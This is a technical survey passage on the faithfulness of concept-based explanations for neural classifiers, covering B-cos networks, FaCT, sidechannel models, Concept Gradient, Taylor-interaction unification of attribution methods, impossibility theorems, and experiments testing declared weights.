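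The architecture itself can also settle which weights to report. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the usual dot product between a unit's weights w and its inputs a with

B-cos(a; w) = ‖a‖ · |cos(a, w)|^B · sign(cos(a, w)), where ‖w‖ = 1

The cosine measures how closely the input a points in the direction of w. Because wᵀa = ‖a‖ cos(a, w), the output also equals |cos(a, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀa. The unit therefore computes a weighted sum whose weights are w times a factor between 0 and 1 that changes with the input. With B = 1 it is an ordinary linear unit. In a stack of such layers, multiplying the layers' weight matrices gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x)x.

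Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, call this property dynamic linearity and use it to divide predictions about molecules and other graphs among the graphs' nodes. They point out that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way. In a ReLU network without biases, the resulting weights are the gradient. Böhle and colleagues write that the weights of ReLU networks, though accurate, generally mean little to people. The case for B-cos layers is that people can read their weights. A unit's output never exceeds ‖a‖ and reaches it only when the inputs align with w, so training that rewards high outputs for the correct class pushes the weights toward patterns typical of that class.

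The weights that a model declares are not necessarily the gradient of its score. Suppose a unit has B = 2, w = (1, 0) and activations (3, 4). The activation vector has length 5 and its cosine with w is 0.6, so the score is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The declared weights are 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0), which suggests that the second activation has no influence. But when the first activation is positive, the score is a₁²/√(a₁² + a₂²), whose gradient at (3, 4) is (0.984, −0.288), so a small increase in the second activation lowers the score.

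| Activations | True score | Predicted with declared weights held fixed | Predicted from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| (3.1, 4) | 1.90 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| (3, 5) | 1.54 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 1.80 | 2.95 |

Raising the second activation turns the input away from w, which lowers the cosine and therefore the weight of the first activation. Removing the second activation raises the score by two thirds, although its declared contribution is zero. Like the windshield in the car example, it affects the score only through another concept's weight. The drift is (0.384, −0.288), which equals the difference between the gradient and the declared weights.

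Both sets of weights add up to the score, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0 = 1.8 and 3 × 0.984 − 4 × 0.288 = 1.8. This follows from Euler's theorem, which applies because doubling both activations doubles the output. The same is true of any plain stack of B-cos layers, so such a network always has two complete explanations, and completeness can't be the reason to prefer one. Raising the exponent B strengthens the alignment that makes the weights readable, but the drift disappears only at B = 1, where the unit is linear. A declared B-cos weight is best understood as a description of the pattern that the unit matched and how well it matched, and it is a poor guide to what would happen if an activation changed.

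### FaCT: exact contributions for learned concepts

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies B-cos layers to concepts. It inserts a sparse autoencoder partway through a trained B-cos image classifier. At each position in the image, the autoencoder replaces the network's features with a few active concepts, in most versions 16 or 32, chosen from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. It then rebuilds the features from those concepts. The later layers receive only the rebuilt features, so every logit depends on the concepts alone. Like the B-cos layers, the autoencoder has no biases, so each logit is exactly the sum, over all concepts and positions, of the concept's weight times its activation. In one picture of a school bus, yellow color contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

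The autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It hardly slowed the network, which took 108 to 112 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 104 seconds for the original.

To test the declared contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from most to least important and recorded how quickly the top logit and the accuracy fell. They used 50 classes with 8 images each, and ranked the same concepts by declared contribution, by saliency (the plain gradient) and by Sobol indices. The Sobol indices needed n(k + 2) runs per image, which came to more than 32,000 even with n = 4, whereas the concept method CRAFT uses n = 32. Ranking by declared contribution produced the steepest falls on both measures in both architectures they tested this way, and the gap was largest at early layers. They report the falls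 as curves, without a summary score for the size of the advantage.

At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The concepts responsible were active in every image, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts store average features needed for every reconstruction. When the researchers protected them from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but the declared contributions still did best.

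The result is less impressive than it sounds because the alternatives were weak. Only a few of the thousands of concepts are active at each position, so a ranking by slope is likely to include many that have a large slope but zero activation, and deleting those changes nothing. Sobol indices don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit, and n = 4 makes them very noisy. Gradient × activation would have been a stronger baseline, since it assigns zero to inactive concepts and, in a plain B-cos stack, also sums to the logit. Deletion in order of importance also tests only the ranking, so a method could get the size of every contribution wrong and still pass.

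Knowing exactly how much a concept added to a logit also doesn't help much if the concept is hard to interpret. In a survey, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the original network's channels, but they still gave some of the concepts low scores.

### Weights can carry information from outside the concepts

FaCT computes its weights from the concept activations, so information from the image can reach the logit only through the concepts. A self-explaining network computes its weights θ(x) from the raw image, so information can also reach the logit through the weights without passing through a concept.

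Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call any route around the concepts a sidechannel. They separate two conditions: the last step is a formula people can follow, such as a weighted sum, and everything that enters the formula has a meaning people understand. In their classification, CBM-AUC, another model by Sawada and Nakamura, meets the first condition because its last step multiplies concepts by weights and adds the results. But the weights belong to the sidechannel, since nobody has tied them to a human meaning. The same reasoning applies to every self-explaining network that computes its weights from the image.

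The Sidechannel Independence Score measures how much a model relies on its sidechannel. It compares the model's usual predictions with those it makes when the sidechannel is replaced by values that don't depend on the input, such as an average over the training data. The score is the share of inputs for which the predicted class stays the same.

The two photographs from the earlier example, both with activations (1, 1), have weights of (5, 0) and (2, 1) and score 5 and 3. If the model answers "car" for scores above 3.5, it gives that answer for the first photograph but not the second. With the average weights, (3.5, 0.5), both photographs score 4. Only the second answer changes, so the independence score is 50%.

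A low score doesn't always mean that the weights depend on outside information. Debot and Marra consider a task in which the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. No fixed weighted sum can solve it, but the weights θ₁ = 1 − c₂ and θ₂ = 1 − c₁ can, and they depend only on the concepts. With the average weights, ½ and ½, the input (1, 1) gets the highest output, although its correct answer is 0. The measure therefore counts interactions between concepts as reliance on the sidechannel. Comparing the weights of inputs with identical activations, like the two photographs, distinguishes these interactions from the use of outside information.

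Debot and Marra tested models on celebrity photographs and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their sidechannels, even when the concepts contained everything the task required and the model could have combined them without the sidechannel. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two runs reduced this reliance, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. For predicting whether a celebrity looks young, a model with a linear last step reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved the model's large weights from unnamed neurons to concepts such as gray hair.

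On digit addition, which was harder, models that are linear in the concepts without their sidechannel were accurate only if they depended on it completely, and the ones that didn't use it were very inaccurate. None of the tested models was a self-explaining network. The closest was Deep Concept Reasoner, which outputs a logical rule for each input by assigning every concept a relevance and a sign.

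The independence score also needs a reasonably large test set. Debot and Marra give an interval of 58% to 62% for a measured score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

### Recovering the slope with Concept Gradient

When information can bypass the concepts, "the slope of the score with respect to a concept" needs a definition. *Concept Gradient* supplies one. It considers the smallest change to the input that raises one concept at a rate of one unit while leaving the other concepts where they are, and measures how fast the score changes along the way. With J_h for the Jacobian of the concepts, the slopes for all concepts together are

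CG = ∇_x f · J_h⁺, where J_h⁺ = J_hᵀ(J_h J_hᵀ)⁻¹

J_h⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J_h, and this formula for it holds when the concept gradients, the rows of J_h, are linearly independent. Many other input changes have the same effect on the concepts. The paper proves that they differ from the smallest such change only in directions that, at least for small steps, leave every concept unchanged, and it ignores those directions.

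For a self-explaining network with a plain sum, this definition leads to a simple result. As the product rule showed, ∇_x f is θᵀJ_h plus the drift d. If the concept gradients are independent, J_h J_h⁺ is the identity matrix, so multiplying by J_h⁺ gives

CG = θᵀ + d · J_h⁺

The concept slope is the declared weight plus the projected drift. The projection keeps only the part of the drift along the directions in which the concepts change. For the B-cos unit, where the activations are the inputs, it keeps all of the drift, so the concept slope is (0.6, 0) + (0.384, −0.288) = (0.984, −0.288).

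The projection also distinguishes two situations that the drift penalty does not. Suppose a network's inputs are the concepts c₁ and c₂ and the background brightness b, all equal to 1. In both rows below, the weight of the windshield is 0.

| Weight of the wheels | Declared weights | Drift | Penalty | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3c₂ | (5, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | (5, 3) |
| 2 + 3b | (5, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | (5, 0) |

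In the first row, the declared weights give the wrong slope for the windshield. In the second row, they give the correct concept slopes but depend on the background. A user needs to know about both problems. Comparing θ with Concept Gradient reveals only the first, but the part of the drift that the projection discards reveals the second.

Real images rarely separate so neatly. A small pixel change that makes a windshield more visible may also brighten the background, and the concept slope then includes the effect of that brightening on the weights. Which change is smallest also depends on whether we measure it in pixels or in the features of a later layer. This ambiguity disappears in an ordinary bottleneck model because the score depends only on the concepts. The formula then returns the head's gradient at any layer before the concepts, provided the concept gradients are independent at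 that layer. The computation is manageable because the matrix to invert has one row and one column per concept, which makes it 10 by 10 for a model like the knee model.

The paper's experiments are on ordinary classifiers, with a second network trained to predict the concepts. In a synthetic test with known slopes of 0.3633 and 0.2271, the mean squared error was 0.0036. Concept activation vectors, an older method that represents each concept as a direction in a layer, had errors between 0.035 and 0.066.

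On bird photographs, the test was whether the 30 highest-ranked of 112 attributes included the ones that the bird has. With one network, Concept Gradient found 98.2% of them and the older method 73.5%. But this result comes from a simpler version that treats each concept separately:

CG_j = ∇_x f · ∇h_j / ‖∇h_j‖²

The joint version, which uses the full pseudo-inverse, found only 31.5%. Picking 30 of the 112 attributes at random would find about 27%.

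In a small example from the paper, the score is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. The joint version gives −9 and 10, which is exactly right because the score equals −9c₀ + 10c₁. The separate version gives 1 and about 1.09 (the paper prints 1.01). The paper's reason for preferring the separate version is that its rankings agree better with human judgment.

However, only the joint version is suitable for checking declared weights. A network with constant weights of −9 and 10 has no drift and behaves exactly like a linear model of its concepts, yet the separate version's results would contradict those weights. The bird test doesn't count against the joint version, because it rewards a method for ranking attributes that are present above those that are absent, and there is no reason to expect a slope measured with the other concepts held fixed to follow that order.

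The large opposite numbers do point to a practical difficulty. The two concepts in the example are almost the same, so changing one while holding the other fixed takes a large and unusual change in the input. When concept gradients are nearly dependent, small errors in them can produce large errors in the joint slopes. Saturation causes a similar problem because the formula then divides by concept gradients close to zero.

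### An attack that changed the concepts but hardly moved the weights

Even correct weights explain a prediction only if the activations they multiply can be trusted. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the activations of a self-explaining network they had trained with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. They searched for changes to a test image, of at most 0.3 per pixel, that made its concept activations resemble those of a different digit without changing the predicted digit.

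In the example shown, an attacked image of a 9 received concept activations close to those of a 2, but the network still classified it as a 9. The weights were "generally unaffected". Across the test set, the concept activations of an attacked image were typically closer to those of an image of another digit than an unaltered image's are to those of its nearest neighbor of the same digit.

Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to change along with the concepts, and they left open why the result differed. The sidechannel is a plausible reason. If nearly the same activations give "9" with the weights of a 9 and "2" with the weights of a 2, then the weights carry much of the information about which digit is in the picture. The concepts would then matter less to the decision than they appear to in the explanation. One displayed case can't establish this, but swapping the weights between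 images would be an easy test.

The attack also exposes a gap in how Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define stability. Their condition limits the change in the weights relative to the change in the activations. A successful attack changes the activations a lot and the weights very little, so this ratio is small and the explanation counts as very stable.

Fixed weights do not prevent such attacks. Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes and applies fixed weights to the distances. Before the attack, the nearest prototype to one image of a 2 was another 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still predicted a 2.

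They propose training the concept encoder on attacked images, or limiting how fast its activations can change with the input. Either could make the activations more reliable, but a network could still encode the answer in its weights.

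## Why do the methods disagree, and by how much?

At (1, 1), insertion credits the wheels with 2 points toward the car score and the windshield with 0. Shapley values give them 3.5 and 1.5, and occlusion gives them 5 and 3. All three calculations are correct. A Taylor expansion around the baseline separates the part of the score the methods agree on from the part they divide differently.

With a baseline of zero, the formula 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ is already such an expansion. The term 2c₁ is linear and involves only the wheels, so every method gives the wheels all 2 points. The term 3c₁c₂ is an interaction, and each method has its own rule for sharing out the term's 3 points. The table also includes 3c₁c₂² because some rules depend on a concept's power, or degree, in the term.

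| Method | What each concept in an interaction term receives | 3c₁c₂ at (1, 1) | 3c₁c₂² at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | The whole term | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Shapley values | An equal share | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | A share proportional to its degree | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 2 |
| Gradient × activation | The whole term times its degree | 3 and 3 | 3 and 6 |

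Curvature in a single concept causes a smaller disagreement. Gradient × activation counts a term such as c₁² twice, while the other four methods count it once.

Interactions can also be negative. In the saturated score 1 − ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂), where either concept alone gives the full score of 1, the interaction is −1. Insertion leaves it out of each concept's attribution, occlusion includes all of it in each, and Shapley values include half of it in each.

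### Fourteen methods as ways of sharing out terms

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, derived such rules for fourteen methods, including Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and two versions of LRP. They also proved that the total interaction of a set of inputs equals its Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. For two concepts, the dividend is

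s(both) − s(first only) − s(second only) + s(neither)

For the car score, the dividend is 5 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 3. We don't need derivatives to compute it, so we can also use it for a ReLU head, which has no Taylor expansion at its kinks. But it doesn't give the degrees, so we can't use it to predict how integrated gradients will split the 3 points.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

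- **Low approximation error:** the attributions cover nearly all the terms of the expansion.
- **No unrelated allocation:** each term goes only to inputs that appear in it.
- **Complete allocation:** the shares of each term add up to that term.

Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three principles: Shapley values, integrated gradients, both DeepLIFT rules, and the variants Deep SHAP and Expected Gradients. Occlusion fails the third principle because it attributes the same part of the output several times. LRP rules that treat positive and negative influences separately fail the second.

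By their account, gradient × activation fails the first principle because it uses only first-order terms. But this verdict depends on expanding the score around the input, whereas the proofs for methods such as occlusion and Shapley values expand it around the baseline. Expanding around the input splits the difference of 5 between the car score and its baseline into 8 − 3, and gradient × activation keeps the 8 and drops the −3. Under an expansion around the baseline, gradient × activation counts the interaction twice, so it fails complete allocation, as occlusion does.

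DeepLIFT's good result also needs qualifying, because the theorems cover only one layer at a time. In the example from Ancona and colleagues, where a network multiplies two activations, DeepLIFT assigned a total of 2 points when the output rose by only 1.

Deng and colleagues checked their formulas, using only first- and second-order terms, against the actual output of seven methods. The average error was at most 0.16% on second-order polynomials and 2.69% on a small sigmoid network. Their baseline was the input plus random noise, so the test is weaker evidence for how the formulas perform with a distant baseline such as zero.

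The three principles narrow the choice of method but don't determine it. For the car score, (5, 0), (2, 3) and (3.5, 1.5) all satisfy the principles, since each gives the interaction's 3 points only to concepts that take part in it. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an attribution can satisfy the principles without being ideal.

An earlier version of the framework, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), also required an unbiased baseline. The later paper dropped this requirement, although the baseline determines how large the terms are. Around (0.5, 0.5), the car score is

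1.75 + 3.5(c₁ − 0.5) + 1.5(c₂ − 0.5) + 3(c₁ − 0.5)(c₂ − 0.5)

At (1, 1), the interaction is now worth 0.75 instead of 3, which is why the methods came closer together with this baseline.

### A bound on the error in the total

Kůr and colleagues ask how far the contributions can be from adding up to the score. Their framework covers concepts taken from a hidden layer of an ordinary network. An encoder computes the concept activations, a decoder rebuilds the layer from them, and the rest of the network computes a score from the rebuilt layer. They define three errors, each a root-mean-square difference over a set of inputs:

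- **Fidelity error:** the difference between the original score and the score from the rebuilt layer.
- **Additivity error:** the difference between the score from the rebuilt layer and the sum of the baseline score and the contributions.
- **Attribution error:** the difference between the original score and that same sum.

The attribution error is at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error, by the triangle inequality. A concept bottleneck model has no layer to rebuild, so its fidelity error is zero and its attribution error is at most the additivity error.

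If the head is affine (linear plus a constant), its output is b + Σ_j a_j c_j, and all three methods return a_j c_j. Insertion computes (b + a_j c_j) − b, occlusion subtracts two scores that differ only in the term a_j c_j, and gradient × activation multiplies the slope a_j by c_j. The additivity error is therefore zero. This holds for logits but generally not for probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear.

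For a curved head, Kůr and colleagues assume that the slopes change by at most M per unit of distance between two sets of activations. With C for the vector of activations, E for the average over inputs and a baseline of zero, they prove that

additivity error ≤ M · √(E‖C‖⁴)

The proof has two steps:

1. Replace the head with a linear function that has the head's slopes at the baseline (for insertion) or at the input (for the other two methods). By Taylor's theorem, this changes the score by at most (M/2)‖C‖².
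2. Compare each contribution with the matching term of the linear function. They differ by at most (M/2)c_j², and these differences again add up to at most (M/2)‖C‖².

Together the steps allow an error of M‖C‖² for each input, and taking the root mean square over inputs gives the bound.

The slopes of the car score are 2 + 3c₂ and 3c₁, so M = 3. At (1, 1), ‖C‖² = 2 and the bound is 6. The score there is 5. Insertion gives a total of 2 and the other two methods give 8, so all three have an error of 3. The bound is twice that because the second step allows for curvature in single concepts, and the car score has none. For gradient × activation, the second step never adds error, so the error is always at most half the bound, and for the car score it equals half.

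With many concepts, there is little room to improve the bound. Take k concepts, all with activation 1, and the score

s = (M/k)(Σ_j c_j)² − (M/2)Σ_j c_j²

With k concepts, the total from insertion is off by M(k − 1), and the bound on this error is Mk. For ten concepts and M = 3, the error is 27 and the bound is 30.

A small additivity error shows only that the total is nearly right, not that the shares are.

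### The bound on a real network

Kůr and colleagues tested their results on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts at two late points in the network, using 25,000 images for each of three random seeds. They fitted the concepts on half of the images and measured the errors on the other half.

Four of the five extraction methods have affine decoders, and the network is also affine after both points. As the theory predicts, insertion, occlusion and gradient × activation agreed, with an additivity error below 0.00002. The contributions therefore added up almost exactly to the rebuilt score, but that score typically differed from the network's own by about 6 on the same scale (the fidelity error). Checking only the additivity error would not have revealed this difference.

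The fifth method has a nonlinear decoder. The table shows results for concepts taken just before the final layer. The second column gives a bound on the attribution error, which includes the fidelity error.

| Concepts | Estimated bound | Additivity error, insertion | Additivity error, occlusion | Additivity error, gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,593 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 1,909 | 1.70 | 3.32 | 0.13 |
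| 50 | 1,726 | 2.40 | 4.46 | 0.09 |

The bound exceeded the actual attribution error by two to three orders of magnitude, so it was useless as an estimate. It also isn't strictly a guarantee here, because the decoder contains a ReLU layer, whose slopes jump, so no finite M exists. Kůr and colleagues estimated M from sampled pairs of nearby activations and note that this gives a value below the true constant. With a ReLU, pairs on either side of a jump can make the estimate arbitrarily large as they get closer together. The theorem does apply to heads with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

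The ReLU layer also helps explain why gradient × activation did best. In a ReLU head, the gradient × activation total is off only by the change in the offset between the baseline and the input. Insertion and occlusion make large changes to single concepts and can cross many kinks.

The error in adding up can also partly offset the error in rebuilding the layer. With more concepts, this brought the attribution error for occlusion below the fidelity error. A total close to the network's score therefore doesn't prove that either source of error is small.

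### Each method fits a line to different inputs

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain the disagreement without Taylor terms. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the score near the input, but with different neighborhoods and different measures of error:

- The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with continuous samples add random noise to the input.
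- Integrated gradients and gradient × activation multiply all the activations by one common random factor, between 0 and 1 for the former and very close to 1 for the latter.
- LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch activations on and off.

A "no free lunch" theorem follows from this. However well a linear explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as that of the best linear fit to the whole function. The proof is short because the second neighborhood only has to include a point where the explanation fails.

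For the car score, the largest error across the four on/off combinations is at least 0.75 for any linear explanation. Adding the scores at (1, 1) and (0, 0) and subtracting those at (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 3, whereas any linear function gives 0. The four errors must make up the difference, so they can't all be smaller than 0.75. The function −0.75 + 3.5c₁ + 1.5c₂ reaches this minimum, with an error of exactly 0.75 at all four points. For a linear head, the unavoidable error is zero, and one explanation can fit every neighborhood.

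Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju recommend choosing methods that recover a model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, the noise-based methods recover the weights, while the others return each weight times its activation. In the car-and-plant model, the noise-based methods give 2 for wheels and −1 for leaves, and the others give 1.8 and −0.2. The test favors slopes (the weights) over contributions (the weights times the activations), so passing it doesn't show which of the two a user needs. Someone who asks how much the wheels added to the car score of 1.6 needs the contribution, 1.8.

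They also show that the choice of neighborhood affects evaluations. On a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country, they changed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction moved. The noise-based methods did best when the features were changed by adding noise, and the others did best when the features were set to zero. An evaluation can therefore favor a method just because both perturb inputs in the same way.

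### What contributions cannot reveal about small changes

The no-free-lunch theorem says that an explanation fails somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that contributions can fail at the very input they are meant to explain. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The method is complete and also linear, meaning that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per concept, each contribution depends only on that concept's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients qualify.
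- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, one that can combine the behavior in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. They consider neural networks of reasonable size rich enough.

Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only a concept's contribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the score responds to changes in that concept near the input. Three heads with a single concept show why:

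| Head | Contribution at c = 1, baseline 0 | Slope at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 |
| 2c − c² | 1 | 0 |
| 3c − 2c² | 1 | −1 |

Each score rises from 0 to 1, so completeness forces a contribution of 1 in every case. The contribution can't show whether a slightly higher activation would raise the score, leave it almost unchanged or lower it.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues add one about averages. For scores of the form acⁿ − c at c = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that a complete and linear contribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This figure is right if the baseline values of c average zero, but their stated condition, that the baseline average of cⁿ lies between 0.5 and 1, isn't enough to guarantee it. For example, with n = 2 and a single baseline at c = 0.775, the condition holds but the sign is wrong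 only about 2% of the time.

They also trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets and tried to predict from each attribution whether raising a feature would raise the output. Predictions from Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly all cases. Predictions from the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much more accurate on tabular data, but not on images.

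Part of the failure on this task probably comes from how they read the contributions. They took a high contribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. But even in a linear model, the contribution and the weight have opposite signs when the feature is below the baseline, as with the faint leaves in the car photograph. This would also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. The theorem isn't affected, because it covers every possible rule for reading a contribution.

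The gradient can still show whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change in a concept, and users can test larger changes by running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a response when the score's rate of change has a known limit. If that limit is 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting that a change of up to 0.05 in one concept moves the score by 0.01. For ten features changed together, they estimate about 20,000 runs. That is a lot of computation for a large image network, but it takes only about 60 million multiplications for a head the size of the knee model's.

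### How much curvature an explanation can tolerate

The slopes alone don't determine how small "sufficiently small" is for the gradient. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this problem into a second impossibility result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They assume that a user knows the prediction and the general type of model, and call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of models that remain possible. This complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

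By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the score is differentiable, and Shapley values are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. An explanation may rule out many functions and still leave a set that is just as complex. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that slopes and curvature are low, and Shapley values if the user knows that the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if the developer attests that it holds throughout a neighborhood, which is close to what the Taylor-linear ideal requires.

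A limit on the curvature of the car score bounds the error of predictions made from its slopes. If both activations fall from 1 to 0.9, the squared distance is 0.02, so with a curvature limit of M = 3, Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the predicted score at 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03. The actual error is also 4.23 − 4.2 = 0.03. Without a limit on curvature, the same slopes would be compatible with any score at (0.9, 0.9).

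Günther and colleagues conclude that pointwise explanations of arbitrarily complex models are "doomed to fail", with consequences for audits and regulation. Their conclusion is convincing when the person receiving the explanation has only a prediction and a list of numbers, as a rejected loan applicant does. The owner of a concept model is better placed because they have access to the head, which is usually small enough to run many times or check for curvature.

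Another option is to attribute interactions to groups of concepts instead of dividing them among single concepts. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. For the car score, a grouped explanation could give 2 points to the wheels, none to the windshield and 3 to the pair. The 3 points no longer have to be divided between the two concepts, which removes the source of disagreement between insertion, occlusion and Shapley values. However, the explanation becomes longer. Ten concepts form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size, so the list stays readable only if most interactions are negligible.

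## How faithful have these methods proved in experiments?

Experiments can test concept weights by comparing them with weights known to be correct, or by changing the concepts and checking whether the score responds as the weights predict. Most published tests change the concepts, usually by deleting them in order of importance. None of the experiments below checks attribution methods against the true slopes of a trained multilayer head. Some test declared weights, one tests a curved head, and the largest recent benchmark covers only a linear final layer.

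### Zeroing a declared weight

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested whether the declared weights of self-explaining networks match the importance of each feature. They removed one feature at a time, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the weights. They compared the declared weights with LIME and SHAP on several tabular data sets, using the columns as concepts, and tested learned concepts on handwritten digits. They claim an advantage for self-explaining networks but show the correlations only as plots, without averages.

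One test removes a concept by setting its weight θ_i to zero. This is said to be more reliable than blacking out pixels, because it is clear what removing a concept means in the model. But when the score is a plain sum, zeroing θ_i lowers it by exactly θ_i h_i, whatever the weights are. The other weights stay fixed, although some of them might have changed if the concept had really been missing. The test therefore checks the arithmetic of the sum but doesn't measure how the model responds to a changed concept.

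The black box described earlier, which turns a finished score into weights, also passes this test. With activations of 1 and 0.5 and a score of 5, its weights are 4 and 2, and zeroing them one at a time lowers the score by 4 and 1. It passes because the larger weight gives the larger drop, even if the black box ignored the second concept when computing the score.

### Stability is not faithfulness

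Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also measured how much an explanation can change between nearby inputs. For each input, they searched the neighborhood for the largest value of

‖change in explanation‖ / ‖change in concepts‖

For post-hoc methods, the measure divides by the change in the raw input instead. Self-explaining networks did "consistently and substantially" better than all seven methods they were compared with, including LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients. In one example, adding noise to a digit changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations.

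Part of this advantage comes from comparing different quantities. The self-explaining network's explanation was its list of weights, while most of the rival methods return contributions. In the linear model s = 2x, both explanations are correct, but they differ in the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input. This ratio is zero for the weight, which is always 2, and 2 for the contribution, which is 2x.

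LIME and SHAP also had only 100 samples per explanation. With so few, LIME can give different answers for the same input, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance greatly inflates it. The search for worst cases, however, favored the rival methods, because a weaker search tends to find less extreme cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could follow gradients for their own network but had to search by trial and error for the others, with 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the rest.

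A faithful explanation sometimes has to change with the input. The slopes of the car score, 2 + 3c₂ and 3c₁, change by 3 for each unit of distance, so a correct list of slopes has a ratio of 3. A method that returned (3.5, 1.5) for every input would have a perfect ratio of 0. The stability results are evidence that the penalty on weight drift makes the declared weights more stable, but they don't show that those weights are right.

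### LIME and weights that a network generates

A direct test would apply a post-hoc method to a model whose weights are visible and compare the method's attributions with those weights. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017) comes close to this test. A contextual explanation network takes a context, such as a satellite image, and a set of readable attributes, such as survey answers. An encoder turns the context into the weights of a linear model, usually by mixing a few linear models from a learned dictionary, and the network applies that model to the attributes.

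The paper includes a theorem that LIME, applied to such a network, recovers the generated weights when its samples stay close to the input. As written, the theorem says only that ever larger errors become ever less likely, which is weak. The argument behind it is more useful. If φ(c) stands for the weights generated from context c, the score of a sample with attributes x′ and context c′ is

x′ · φ(c′) = (x′ − x) · φ(c′) + x · φ(c′)

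Weight drift enters through the last term, which changes only when the weights do. The proof leaves this term out by centering the attributes. In the proof, the context and attributes also vary independently, so even if the term were included, it would be noise that a regression with an intercept averages out.

A self-explaining network computes its activations and its weights from the same input, so the last term changes with the concepts. Suppose the car model's declared weights are 2 + 3c₂ and 0. With small noise around (1, 1), LIME returns (5, 3), whereas the declared weights at that point are (5, 0). The theorem therefore doesn't carry over to self-explaining networks. A disagreement there wouldn't prove LIME wrong either, since 3 is the true slope of the output with respect to the windshield concept.

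The experiment that accompanies the theorem tests the effect of degrading the readable attributes, not the theorem itself. In *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) used handwritten digits and film reviews, with attributes such as scaled-down pixels or word counts. They added noise to the attributes or kept only a random subset of them. The contextual network's error rose as the attributes got worse. LIME explained separate networks that never saw the attributes, and its linear models matched those networks' predictions almost perfectly even when the attributes were very noisy.

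Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations built on poor features can be misleading, and the result supports this. LIME fits new weights for each input, and at a single input almost any features can reproduce the output with suitable weights, so matching a prediction is not evidence that the weights are faithful. But the experiment does not test the theorem, because LIME and the contextual network explained different models and LIME's weights were therefore never compared with the weights the network generated.

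### When the generated weights give away the answer

A model can use the weights it declares, and those weights can still explain nothing. *Contextual Explanation Networks* notes that if the context predicts the class well, the encoder can learn to output one set of weights for each class, so the attributes no longer matter. On a toy data set, the network chose between two linear models and used each for points of only one class.

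The proposed remedy is a training term that rewards uncertainty about the class when only the weights are known. The term measures this uncertainty as the conditional entropy H(Y | θ), which is zero if the weights determine the class and at most one bit for two equally likely classes. With this term, the two linear models in the toy example separated the classes within each context.

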